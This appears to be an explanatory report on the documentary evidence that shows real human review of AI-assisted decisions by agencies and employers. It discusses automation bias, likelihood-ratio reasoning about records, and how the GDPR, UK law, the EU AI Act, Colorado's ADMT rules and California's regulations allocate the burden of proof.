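# Documentary evidence of meaningful human authority over AI-assisted institutional decisions

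## What has to be proved, and what makes a record evidence of it

Benefits agencies, employers, health insurers, grant funders, immigration offices and online work platforms use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide individual cases. A system produces an AI output, such as a score, rank, classification, recommendation or draft text, and an employee then approves, changes or rejects it. A decision about a person or organisation is AI-assisted if an AI output was available to the human who supposedly decided, or shaped what that human saw. When somebody challenges such a decision, the institution often replies that a person made it. In this report, the decision-maker is the person the institution names.

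Suppose a housing benefit office refuses a claim, and the claimant asks who decided. The file contains a caseworker's name, a time (14:32) and an AI recommendation to refuse, which matches the outcome. This file is equally consistent with a caseworker who read the payslips, weighed the recommendation and agreed with it, and with one who clicked "approve" on forty recommendations in a row. The second case is nominal review, meaning human sign-off that leaves the AI output in effect as the decision. The match between recommendation and outcome doesn't show which kind of review took place, because a careful reviewer would also agree with a fairly accurate system most of the time.

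Loring and Baptista point out in *The Difference Between an AI Control and a Description of One* (2026) that an approval record may establish that someone approved without showing what information the reviewer had, whether she evaluated the case independently, or why she accepted the recommendation. The institution also has a stake in how those questions are answered. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, says in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that adding a human should not become a way to deflect accountability for the system's decisions. The factual problem is the same everywhere, although laws differ on who must prove what when a record is this incomplete.

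### Four things to show

"A person decided" bundles together four claims, and an institution can have good evidence for one of them and none for the rest.

Pre-decision access is the decision-maker's actual opportunity to see the case material and the AI output while the outcome could still change. Suppose a clerk opens a benefit claim and its AI score two days before the refusal goes out, to check a postal address. She had access, but she formed no view of the claim, her account was read-only, and nobody would have reopened the claim at her request.

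Independent judgement is a view of the case that the decision-maker reached by weighing material other than the AI output, and that could have differed from that output. For example, the day after a health insurer sends a refusal, one of its doctors might read the patient's notes closely as a training exercise and conclude that the treatment was necessary. Her judgement is independent, but she read the notes too late for pre-decision access, and she can neither stop the refusal nor undo it.

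Practical command means the working ability to reject, change or stop an outcome, with the time, permissions and standing to do so. A recruitment manager who could cancel any batch of rejection letters, and had the time and senior backing to do it, would have practical command even if his screen showed only a batch number. He would have it without being able to read the applications or having any opinion about them. Once the letters were sent, he could not reinstate an applicant.

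Power of correction is the ability to undo a wrong decision and its effects, and to have the cause fixed. For example, when a supplier reports a fault in a grant funder's scoring formula, an official at the funder may work directly from the supplier's list to restore the lost money and order engineers to fix the formula. She saw no applications before they were refused, judged none of them, and could not have stopped any of the refusals.

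The definition of practical command should include time and standing, because two reviewers with the same software permissions may not be equally able to reject an output. Loring and Baptista compare a reviewer who can technically reject an output but has to clear several hundred items by the end of the day with one who has the time and institutional support to disagree.

The four elements resemble the conditions that *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives for a human supervisor to be able to reduce the risks of an AI system. The supervisor needs causal power (she can make a relevant change), epistemic access (she knows enough about the situation), self-control (she can choose a course of action and follow it through) and fitting intentions (she wants to reduce the risk). Epistemic access corresponds roughly to pre-decision access,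 and causal power to practical command. The paper expressly excludes "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a workplace that by default disregards what the reviewer does. It counts the reversal of faulty decisions as part of oversight but does not make it a separate condition.

The larger difference is that independent judgement replaces self-control and fitting intentions, which are states of mind that leave no direct trace in a file. Independent judgement is somewhat easier to document, because forming a view usually involves reading something, comparing it with something else and writing something down. However, a diligent reviewer with bad motives would still meet this requirement.

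Even a well-meaning reviewer can lose her independence without noticing. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion and overlook evidence against it. Researchers can measure it by counting the cases in which someone first judged correctly and then accepted a wrong output, a method that *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on computational pathology, takes from an earlier review. The bias does not require laziness, but inconvenience seems to increase it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Proof that the caseworker opened the payslips therefore does not establish that they affected her view.

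### Records made at the time, and what institutions offer instead

ISO's *Information and documentation* (2016), the international standard on records management, describes a record as information that an organisation or person creates, receives and keeps as evidence and as an asset, to meet legal obligations or in the course of business. Under the standard, people with direct knowledge of the facts, or the systems that routinely carry out the transaction, should create the record at the time of the event or soon afterwards.

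A contemporaneous record meets a slightly stricter condition, which is that it was made during the events or so soon afterward that its author could not yet know that anyone would challenge the decision. Once a challenge arrives, staff know which account would help. A caseworker's note from the next morning can qualify, unless the claimant's solicitor has already telephoned to challenge the decision. An audit log, a software-generated record of who did what in a system and when, usually qualifies without human effort. People can alter or backdate both notes and logs, but that is a separate problem.

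Institutions often answer a challenge with documents that fail this condition. A policy that requires human review, or a job description that gives caseworkers final authority, was written before the case and would read the same whatever happened in it. Loring and Baptista distinguish the stated control (the rule on paper), the operating control (the training, access, time and permissions that carry the rule out) and the evidence of operation (what the process left behind in a given case or period). Policies and job descriptions belong to the stated control. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) also denies that declaring human oversight proves it, and recommends reading individual cases closely and checking, for example, how much time reviewers spend and why they reject outputs. A policy is useful as evidence only when the record departs from it. If the policy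 required a written reason in every file and this file has none, the institution needs to explain the gap.

Later testimony concerns the right case, but the witness now knows about the dispute and may not know how much the AI output influenced her. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had 278 people rate four Amazon products in stages, after reading the product description, an AI summary of customer reviews and the reviews themselves. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, but the summaries sometimes shifted their judgements more. Wang and colleagues infer that people may underestimate the influence of AI summaries. This is a reasonable inference, but helpfulness is not quite the same as influence, and choosing a product such as a dog leash for a friend is very different from deciding a benefit claim.

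A second experiment qualifies that inference. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people to rank three comparably promising stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking fixed in advance, and rank them again. When the AI tailored its arguments to the participant's own circumstances and values, the share who reconsidered rose from 35.0% to 59.2%. These participants reported feeling more influenced, so people can notice influence, but they did not rate the AI as any more correct or trustworthy. A caseworker who testifies that she never thought much of the tool may therefore be sincere and still have followed it.

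After-the-fact reasons, meaning an explanation that someone writes once the institution has made the decision or faces a challenge to it, are weaker than they look. In the first "choice blindness" experiment, which *Restoring sight in choice blindness* recounts, participants picked the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice. On some trials the experimenter had secretly swapped the pictures. Participants called out the swap in only 13% of those trials, and in most of the others they gave reasons for a choice they had not made. (The same paper reports pupil and behavioural evidence of covert detection, so a participant who raised no objection may still have registered something.)

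Psychologists call it confabulation when a person who doesn't know the answer to a question offers one anyway, without intending to deceive. *Stranger than Fiction* describes the classic case, in which Richard Nisbett and Tim Wilson asked shoppers to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned position when giving their reasons. A caseworker who spent an hour on a claim has far more to remember than a shopper making a trivial choice, but the caseworker can also give a fluent, honest explanation that describes reasoning that never took place.

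Some facts are also lost unless someone records them at the time. In a reply to Phiri (2026), a European Commission forum thread titled *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, Royce Priem argues that what a clinician saw and whether she could still intervene exist only at the moment of decision, and that no later documentation can reconstruct them. This is one commenter's opinion and probably a little too strong, since engineers could sometimes rebuild a screen from old versions of the model and the case file. But few offices keep those versions unless they plan to.

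### Could, did, and made a difference

Contemporaneous records differ in what they can establish. Records of opportunity bear on what the caseworker could do. They include a permissions table that lets her account reverse a refusal, or a rota that allows her twenty minutes per claim. Records of conduct bear on what she did. They include a log entry for her opening the payslips at 14:10, or the note she typed at 14:25. Records of effect bear on whether her involvement made a difference. The clearest are records of an override (a human decision that departs from the AI output), where the file contains both the AI's draft refusal and the final award.

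Evidence of opportunity does not establish conduct, and evidence of conduct does not establish effect. The reverse inferences are stronger. If the caseworker changed a refusal to an award and the money went out, she must have had some ability to change it. But she might have reversed the refusal on a whim, so an override does not prove that she exercised judgement. *Just AI Governance* cautions that a high correction rate does not by itself amount to desirable oversight. Where she agreed with the AI output, there may be no visible effect, and the case for her authority then rests on opportunity and conduct.

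The most common mistake is to treat a record of one of these as a record of another. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026), a technical report on AI systems that carry out chains of actions, gives the example of a bare log, which records that an action occurred, when it occurred, and whether the rules permitted it. Whether a human was able to intervene depends on whether she had the authority and a usable stretch of time to do so at the point of decision. No procedure can derive that from the log's contents, even if a seal proves that nobody tampered with them.

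Janssen concludes that a record can settle such a question only if it contains a label that ties the event to the category at issue and the relation on which the answer depends. For the housing claim, "approved, user 4471, 14:32" would need a label marking it as a decision on the claim rather than an acknowledgement of receipt. It would also need links to the permissions user 4471 held at 14:32 and to the time the refusal became final. Meeting this condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a fully labelled record can still be false. Janssen supports the condition with constructed cases and has not yet reported results from a planned test with expert panels. The condition covers only yes-or-no findings about particular events, so it suits pre-decision access and practical command better than the quality of someone's judgement.

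### When a record is evidence

A record is evidence of human authority only so far as it is likelier to exist under real authority than under nominal review. Real authority means a decision in which all four elements were present. Pandya (2025), in *Relevance, Probative Value, and Preponderance of the Evidence*, a law teacher's handout, approaches any item of evidence by considering how probable it is that the item would exist in a world where the asserted fact is true. Dividing that figure by the probability of the same item under the rival account gives the likelihood ratio:

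likelihood ratio = P(record, given real authority) ÷ P(record, given nominal review)

A ratio above 1 supports real authority, a ratio below 1 supports nominal review, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves the matter where it stood. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) sets out how to update on it:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds before anyone looks at the record, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The figures in the following table are invented, and the last column assumes even prior odds.

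| What the file contains | Share of real reviews | Share of nominal reviews | Likelihood ratio | Resulting probability of real authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-off with name and time | 99% | 98% | about 1 | about 50% |
| Dated note with case-specific facts | 80% | 10% | 8 | about 89% |
| No such note | 20% | 90% | about 0.22 | about 18% |

The sign-off is almost no evidence of a real review, because reviewers who only click through nearly always produce one too. A note such as "March payslip includes back pay; still over the limit without it" is much stronger evidence. Someone who had only clicked through would rarely have written it, so it raises the odds of a real review from 1:1 to 8:1, a probability of about 89%.

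The prior odds matter as much as the likelihood ratio. Suppose nine in ten of the office's reviews are nominal, so the prior odds that a review is real are 1:9. The same note then raises the odds to 8:9, a probability of about 47%. It is the prosecutor's fallacy to conclude that a review with a note is 80% likely to be real because 80% of real reviews have one.

The ratio also depends on how the office produces its notes. If the office makes notes compulsory and lets software draft them, the shares might become 95% and 70%. The ratio would then fall to about 1.4, and a note would raise a 50% probability to only about 58%. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on generative models that build, defend and test software, similarly requires each of its indicators of effective human review to make failure visible.

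Whether the ratio is near 1 also depends on which two explanations are being compared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a murder suspect whom someone saw driving towards a small town. The sighting fits both the prosecution's story that he went there to kill and his own story that he was visiting his mother, but it clearly bears on whether he was in the town. Similarly, a sign-off is decent evidence that someone used the caseworker's user account at the approval step if the alternative is that no human touched the case, but it does not help distinguish a caseworker who made the decision from one who only clicked to approve it.

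Using probability theory to weigh evidence at trial remains a minority position among legal scholars, and some critics object that the numbers are arbitrary. The objection has some force here, because to fill in the table honestly, an institution would need to know which of its past reviews were nominal, and that is usually what is in dispute. An investigator can still make the comparison without exact figures, by considering whether the same documents would be in the file if the caseworker had approved the decision without really reviewing it. "Almost certainly" and "hardly ever" are often defensible answers.

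When a file contains several records, their likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the records are independent. Two independent records with a ratio of 8 each have a combined ratio of 64, which raises a probability of 50% to over 98%. Records are not independent if one comes from another or if the same error could affect both. The caseworker's name in the case header, the log entry and the "reviewed by" line in the refusal letter may all come from the single click at 14:32, in which case together they are no stronger evidence than the click alone.

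## What the law requires to be shown, and by whom

If the housing benefit office can produce only the 14:32 click, the law decides whether the office or the claimant loses for lack of better evidence. Laws also differ in the consequences of nominal review for the institution. Under EU data protection law, nominal review can make the decision unlawful, while in Colorado its main effect is that the institution must give the person a notice, an explanation and a chance to have the decision reconsidered.

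### The EU: when a decision is solely automated

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, meaning one made without meaningful human involvement, that affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. An institution may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the institution relies on contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

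Under the 2018 guidelines on automated decisions from the EU's data protection regulators, a decision can still be "solely" automated for the purposes of Article 22 when someone is paid to click "approve", because a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. This comes close to requiring practical command and independent judgement, and the reviewer also needs pre-decision access to consider the data before deciding. The regulators tell institutions to document the degree of human involvement, and the stage at which it happens, in their data protection impact assessment. But that assessment describes a process, usually before the first case arrives, so it can't show what happened to a particular claimant.

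Article 22 does not list the records that would prove meaningful involvement in a single case. The burden still falls mainly on the institution, because Article 5(2) requires it to demonstrate that it complies with the regulation's principles. Amsterdam's Court of Appeal ruled against Uber in 2023 after the company failed to show that its staff had played more than a symbolic part in dismissing certain drivers.

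The EU Court of Justice extended Article 22 in *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21, December 2023). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells lenders a score for how likely a person is to repay. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked the agency to explain her score and received only a general outline. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that the lenders made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. The Court reasoned that Article 22 would otherwise not apply to the agency, and that the lender, to which it did apply, usually could not explain how the score was calculated.

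After *SCHUFA*, the agency may have taken a solely automated decision even if a lender's employee signed every refusal. The relevant evidence is then what lenders did with low scores, and the agency may not hold it. The Court did not say how heavily a lender must rely on a score to "draw strongly" on it. A lender that refuses nearly everyone with a low score is close to the facts of the case, but a lender that assessed every applicant independently would also refuse most low-scoring applicants if the score was accurate.

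### The UK: the same test with a different consequence

The UK kept the GDPR in amended form after leaving the EU. On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new text defines a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone assessing whether there was such involvement must consider, among other things, how far the institution reached the decision through profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of personal characteristics.

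The reform also relaxed the general restriction on decisions made by machine alone. An institution may now make significant decisions this way using most kinds of data, if it tells the person about them and lets her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health data. If a British employer's human review turns out to have been nominal, the rejection is not automatically unlawful, but the employer should have provided these safeguards. An employer that believed a person was deciding probably did not provide them.

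The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new articles in March 2026. Under the draft, a person should review every case before the decision applies, and the organisation should keep records of the review. This rules out sampling. If a caseworker reads one refusal in ten and releases the other nine unread, her review of that one does not count as human involvement in the other nine. The timing requirement corresponds to pre-decision access, so a later appeal cannot make an automated decision count as a human one. The draft gives the regulator's reading of the Act, and a court could interpret the Act differently.

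### The EU AI Act: logs of the system, but rarely of the reviewer

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, public benefits, credit scoring, health insurance and immigration. Under Article 14, the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They should be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer, the institution that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

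Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act cover people's practical control over a system in more detail than the GDPR does, but through requirements on design and staffing. A benefits agency could buy a system with a working "reverse" button, train its caseworkers and authorise them to use it, and still have no evidence that anyone opened a particular claim. Compliance with these articles produces records that caseworkers were able to intervene, but a claimant who disputes a refusal usually needs records of what they did.

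Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If a claimant learns about the AI output after eight months, the agency may have lawfully deleted the logs. The general logging duty covers events that help people spot risks and monitor how the system operates. It does not specifically require the log to record who reviewed an output or what that person read.

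Article 12(3) requires logs to identify the people who verified a result, but only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. These logs must also record when each use started and ended, the reference database, and the input data that led to a match. Article 14(5) requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with an exception for some police, immigration and border uses. Article 12 contains no similar logging duty for a system that ranks job applicants or flags benefit claims.

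None of the high-risk duties applies yet to the uses described here. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027.

### Colorado: which decisions the Act covers

Colorado has written the most detailed rules on evidence. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* created the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and replaces a broader 2024 law that never came into operation. The bill passed the state Senate by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, according to Luitel (2026) in *Clock is ticking on Colorado's new AI rules*.

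The Act applies to an AI tool if its output "materially influences" a decision about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services. To do so, the output must be more than a de minimis (trivial) factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) emphasises that there is no general exception for human review. An employer can therefore have a person check every output and still fall under the Act.

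The Act excludes tools used solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review, although a tool that drafts a refusal is hard to distinguish from one that recommends it. The Act lists public benefits among its subjects, but Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the cover letter to the October draft of the rules says the Act does not apply to state and local governments. The Act would therefore not bind a county's housing benefit office, but it would bind a private employer that ranks job applicants.

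### How two proposed standards became one

The Act does not define "de minimis", but it allows the attorney general to clarify material influence through presumptions and examples. In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) proposed two definitions and invited comments on which to adopt.

Under the stricter definition (Standard 1), an output was de minimis only if its effect on the outcome was trifling, trivial or incidental, and it did not become de minimis just because other factors mattered more. Under the looser definition (Standard 2), an output was de minimis if it was not a substantial factor, which could be the case where independent information played a significantly larger role. If an employer gave a candidate's interview 70% of the weight and her AI score 30%, the score would bring the decision under the Act on the stricter definition,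 because 30% is hardly trifling. On the looser one, the employer could argue that the interview played a significantly larger role and that the Act therefore did not apply.

Both versions contained the same presumption. The Department would presume material influence if the output concerned the individual, if the decision-maker reviewed it or the employer used it to screen what she saw, and if the outcome was consistent with it. The two versions differed in the evidence that could rebut the presumption:

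| Stricter definition (any one might do) | Looser definition (listed together) |
|---|---|
| The decision-maker recorded her own judgement before the output was available to her | She independently reviewed substantial, relevant information other than the output |
| She never viewed the output | The outcome was consistent with that information |
| She decided against the output | She had authority to decide on the basis of her own review |
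| She applied a documented and consistent cut-off, such as a minimum grade average | She had the subject knowledge to understand the information |
| Other persuasive evidence showed independent judgement | |

Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, judged that employers with today's workflows could more easily meet the looser test and so claim that a tool fell outside the Act. This seems right, even though the looser test requires employers to show more things together. Many hiring managers look at a CV as well as a score, but very few write down a view before they open the score.

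Business groups wanted at least the looser version. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, had already asked for a presumption that general-purpose AI tools do not trigger the Act when a human retains full authority over the decision. In September the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* warned that the stricter version could cover almost any output that a decision-maker reviewed and happened to agree with.

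One argument for the stricter version is the wording of the Act, which covers every output that is more than de minimis and affects the outcome. A factor with 30% of the weight is not de minimis in any ordinary sense. Another argument is that people sometimes underestimate how far an AI summary has moved them, as Wang and colleagues inferred from their product-rating experiment. A manager who saw the score first may therefore be unable to tell how much it influenced her later assessment. A judgement she recorded before the score was available does not have this problem. The looser definition depends on how large a role the output played compared with other information, which she may not know. Consumer groups also pressed for stronger rules. EPIC, a privacy organisation, joined the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay in filing comments, and one of EPIC's lawyers testified at the public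 hearing on 26 October.

After reading more than sixty comments, the Department published a single interim draft on 6 October. It chose the looser definition, which the Chamber welcomed in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). But it kept the presumption and some of the stricter version's evidence. As Crenshaw describes the draft, consistently applied cut-offs or "other contemporaneous evidence" could still rebut the presumption.

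The remaining dispute concerned the condition that the outcome be consistent with the tool's output. Crenshaw objects that this condition confuses correlation with causation, because the presumption covers a trained reviewer who reaches the same conclusion on independent grounds. He notes that this happens more often as the tool becomes more accurate. He adds that the condition weakens the incentive to have humans review anything, and that the Act requires the output to affect the outcome, not merely match it.

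The point about correlation is correct. Agreement alone is almost worthless as evidence of influence, as with the matching recommendation in the housing file. But a presumption determines who has to produce evidence; it doesn't establish that influence occurred. The employer can produce that evidence far more easily than the applicant or the attorney general, because the employer knows what the manager read and can have her write it down. The argument about incentives is weaker. An employer can rebut the presumption only if someone did a real review and left evidence of it, so employers have more reason to review applications and keep records. The presumption is hardest on an employer whose manager reviewed every application carefully but kept no notes.

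Witnesses at the October hearing also disagreed about cases in which the tool and an independent human review produce the same result, according to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026). Some asked the Department to specify what evidence would show that a human had decided independently.

### The adopted presumption and the evidence that rebuts it

The Department adopted the rules on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the central provisions. Under Rule 6.2, an output that ranks, scores, classifies or makes a recommendation about someone is "presumed to Materially Influence" the decision if the deployer, here the employer, looked at it before or while deciding.

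The disputed condition, that the outcome match the tool's output, seems to have been removed from the test for the presumption. Neither Staney's quotations nor the summary in Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) includes it. The summary lists three ways for a tool to exert material influence: the decision-maker reviews its output, the employer uses it to filter or narrow the information the decision-maker considers, or the employer uses it to decide without meaningful human involvement. A decision contrary to the output now appears among the evidence that can rebut the presumption. If the condition was removed, the Chamber obtained the deletion it had requested, but the deletion widened the presumption. An employer that went against the tool was previously outside the presumption and now has to show that it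 went against the tool, which should be easy if it kept both the output and the outcome.

The rule's evidence for rebuttal, as Staney reports it, can be set beside the records an employer might have:

| What the employer may show | A record that could show it | What that record bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Independent review of substantial information other than the output | Dated interview notes, marked work samples | Conduct |
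| The time reasonably necessary for that review | Calendar entries, number of candidates per day | Opportunity |
| Authority to conduct her own review | Written delegation, system permissions | Opportunity |
| Expertise in the subject | Training and work history | Opportunity |
| A decision contrary to the output | The stored output next to the final outcome | Effect |

Time did not appear in either of the August lists. A manager with full authority but no time would lack practical command, so adding time brings the rule closer to requiring it. An employer can usually document expertise and authority for every decision at once, from a personnel file. That evidence would look the same whether or not the manager had read an application, so the independent review is the item that separates real authority from nominal review.

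A decision contrary to the tool's output is strong evidence that the manager did not simply follow the tool, but it doesn't prove that the tool had no influence. Suppose she would have ranked a candidate first on his interview alone. The tool ranks him ninth, and after seeing this she ranks him third and hires the two people above him. The tool's ranking may still be the reason he wasn't hired, even though she didn't follow it.

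In the hiring example in Rule 6.3, a manager reviews samples of the candidates' work and interviews all of them, but she also sees the score an AI tool gave each one. The Department still presumes that the score had a material influence, because she saw it while deciding. She can probably rebut the presumption "so long as the hiring manager can provide evidence of the review". If she instead hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, she has no such evidence, and the presumption stands.

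Suppose the manager has five candidates for a sales job. She marks their work samples on Monday, interviews each of them for 45 minutes on Tuesday, and on Wednesday opens the AI scores and rejects Ms Ortiz, whose score is the lowest. Her note from Tuesday reads, "Could not explain the discount she proposed in the sample; no experience with contracts over $50,000." The note is useful evidence because it is specific to Ms Ortiz, draws on material other than the score, and was written before the manager saw the score. Her calendar shows that she had time. A note written on Wednesday afternoon would still help, but she might have looked for weaknesses because of the low score. A company policy that managers "exercise independent judgement in all hiring decisions" would add almost nothing.

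The example is easy partly because the manager interviews everyone. Barnes & Thornburg describe a process that is probably more common, in which an employer receives several hundred applications, an AI tool ranks them, and the manager mainly interviews the people at the top. If she interviews 20 of 300 applicants, she may have excellent notes on those 20, but the file contains only a rank and a rejection for each of the other 280. Evidence that she assessed the finalists independently doesn't show that she assessed anyone else, and most of the people who might complain are among the 280. The employer would need evidence that somebody read their applications too or, if the final rule kept that route from the October draft, that they failed a documented cut-off unrelated to the ranking.

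Staney, who has worked in recruitment for twenty years, cannot remember anyone asking a recruiter to show how she decided on a candidate. Companies measured how fast recruiters worked and bought AI tools partly to speed them up. Under the adopted rule, that speed can be used as evidence against the employer.

### What the presumption settles

The presumption determines only whether the Act covers a decision, not whether the decision was wrong or discriminatory or the human review was poor. If the manager has no notes on Ms Ortiz, the employer has to treat its tool as covered. It must give notice that it uses the tool, explain an adverse decision within 30 days, let the applicant correct inaccurate data and, to the extent commercially reasonable, offer a human review afterwards. An employer that had done all of this from the start could leave the presumption unrebutted without violating the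 Act.

*Colorado's Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that the Act creates no private right to sue but sets out how developers and deployers share fault when someone brings a discrimination claim under other state law. An applicant still has to prove that claim. An employer that rebuts the presumption has shown only that the tool did not materially influence the decision, and the manager's own judgement may still have been biased.

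The explanation that the employer sends can also become evidence. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* required it to describe the roles of both the tool and any human reviewers. One example was a letter stating that the AI score had the same weight as the scores from the employees who interviewed the candidate. Such a letter is weak evidence of what happened because it comes after the decision, but it commits the employer to an account that somebody can check against the interview scores.

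The Act's record-keeping duty is of limited help. Deployers must keep the records reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance for at least three years after a decision. The Colorado General Assembly gave as examples the tool's version identifiers, changelogs and documentation of changes made to reduce harm, all of which concern software. The Act also defines a deployer as someone who deploys a *covered* tool. Read literally, this provision does not require an employer to keep anything if it considers its tool outside the Act. That employer will need interview notes if the attorney general disagrees, so it would be prudent to keep them for three years regardless.

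Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. Each violation carries a fine of up to $20,000, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026). Staney notes that the Act allows 60 days to cure violations.

The rules had been adopted but were not yet final in early December 2026. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) lists the remaining steps: the attorney general issues a formal opinion, the Department files the rules and the opinion with the secretary of state, and the rules become final twenty days after publication.

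A federal lawsuit could delay enforcement much longer. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado in April 2026 over the 2024 law, and the US Justice Department joined on its side. With the parties' agreement, the court barred the attorney general from enforcing that law or its replacement until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request to block the Act. xAI has 28 days after the final rules are adopted to file that request, and Moore & Van Allen caution that it may never do so. Luitel describes the order as covering violations that occur before the freeze ends. If that is right, a rejection in January 2027 might never lead to enforcement, even if the court upholds the Act.

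### California's narrower threshold, and the laws compared

California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making also start to apply on 1 January 2027, but Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls their thresholds vastly different. The regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. For human involvement to count, the decision-maker must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

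These conditions resemble Colorado's looser definition, and Mondaq's *Revised Draft Rules For The Colorado ADMT Act And Conversational AI Act* (2026) observes that Colorado's chosen standard came closer to California's but added the rebuttable presumption. A manager who sees an AI score and interviews every candidate is outside the California regulations if she meets the three conditions. Under Colorado's presumption, the same manager is covered by the Act unless her employer produces evidence to rebut it. California's definition does not mention time, so a manager's haste matters only if it kept her from analysing anything.

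A separate California statute on automated systems in employment, SB 947, takes effect in July 2027. The governor signed it in September 2026.

| Law | Elements that the test covers | Record it calls for | Who has to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Independent judgement and practical command; access by implication; correction through the right to contest | No set form | The institution, under its general duty to demonstrate compliance |
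| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Meaningful involvement; on the ICO's draft, review of every case before the decision applies; correction as a safeguard | Records of the review, under the draft | The institution, under the same general duty |
| EU AI Act (from December 2027) | Practical command, through design and staffing | System logs for at least six months; reviewers' names only for remote biometric identification | Provider and deployer, each for its own duties |
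| Colorado | Independent judgement and practical command; access by implication; correction on request | Evidence of the review, and of time, authority and expertise | The deployer, once it has reviewed the output |
| California privacy regulations | Independent judgement in part (analysis of the output with other information); practical command | No set form | No presumption against the business |

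Suppose the hiring manager interviewed Ms Ortiz, thought carefully about her application, agreed with the low score and wrote nothing down. In California, the manager may well have met all three conditions, and no presumption requires the employer to prove it at the outset. In Colorado, the presumption would probably stand, and the employer would owe Ms Ortiz an explanation and the other rights of a person affected by a covered tool. Under the GDPR, the employer would have to demonstrate that the manager's involvement was meaningful. If it could not, and none of the exceptions applied, a court could treat the rejection as an unlawful solely automated decision, even though the manager had made it herself. The AI Act's logs would help very little, since they could show that the system had scored Ms Ortiz but not that anyone had interviewed her.

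## Whether the record itself can be trusted

The interview notes on Ms Ortiz help her employer only if the manager wrote them, did so before opening the AI scores, and kept any unfavorable pages. The same concerns about authorship, timing and completeness apply to the 14:32 click in the housing file. A safeguard that addresses one of these concerns often doesn't address the others.

### Whose act the record shows

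An individual log-in ties an action to credentials, such as a password, that the institution issued to one person. The entry "Approved, user 4471, 14:32" shows that someone or something used the caseworker's account to approve the refusal. It doesn't show that she was at the keyboard, because she may have left her screen unlocked or lent a colleague her password. Some offices reduce this uncertainty by also requiring a code from the employee's phone. The code is better evidence if employees must enter it at the approval step, since a code entered at 09:00 is weak evidence of who was at the desk at 14:32.

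A log-in also does not show whether the person was entitled to decide. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) is a draft design for systems in which AI agents act on people's behalf. It distinguishes authentication, which identifies an actor, from authority, which defines what that actor may do. A trainee with a valid account may have no power to refuse claims, so the office also needs a record of the delegation in force on the day of the decision.

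An electronic signature can be anything from a name typed at the foot of an email to a cryptographic signature. To make a cryptographic signature, software computes a digest of the document, which is a short string that depends on every character of the content. It then signs the digest with the signer's secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key signed this exact text. Under the EU's eIDAS Regulation, an "advanced" signature must, among other things, identify the signer, be made by means she can keep under her sole control, and make any later change to the document detectable.

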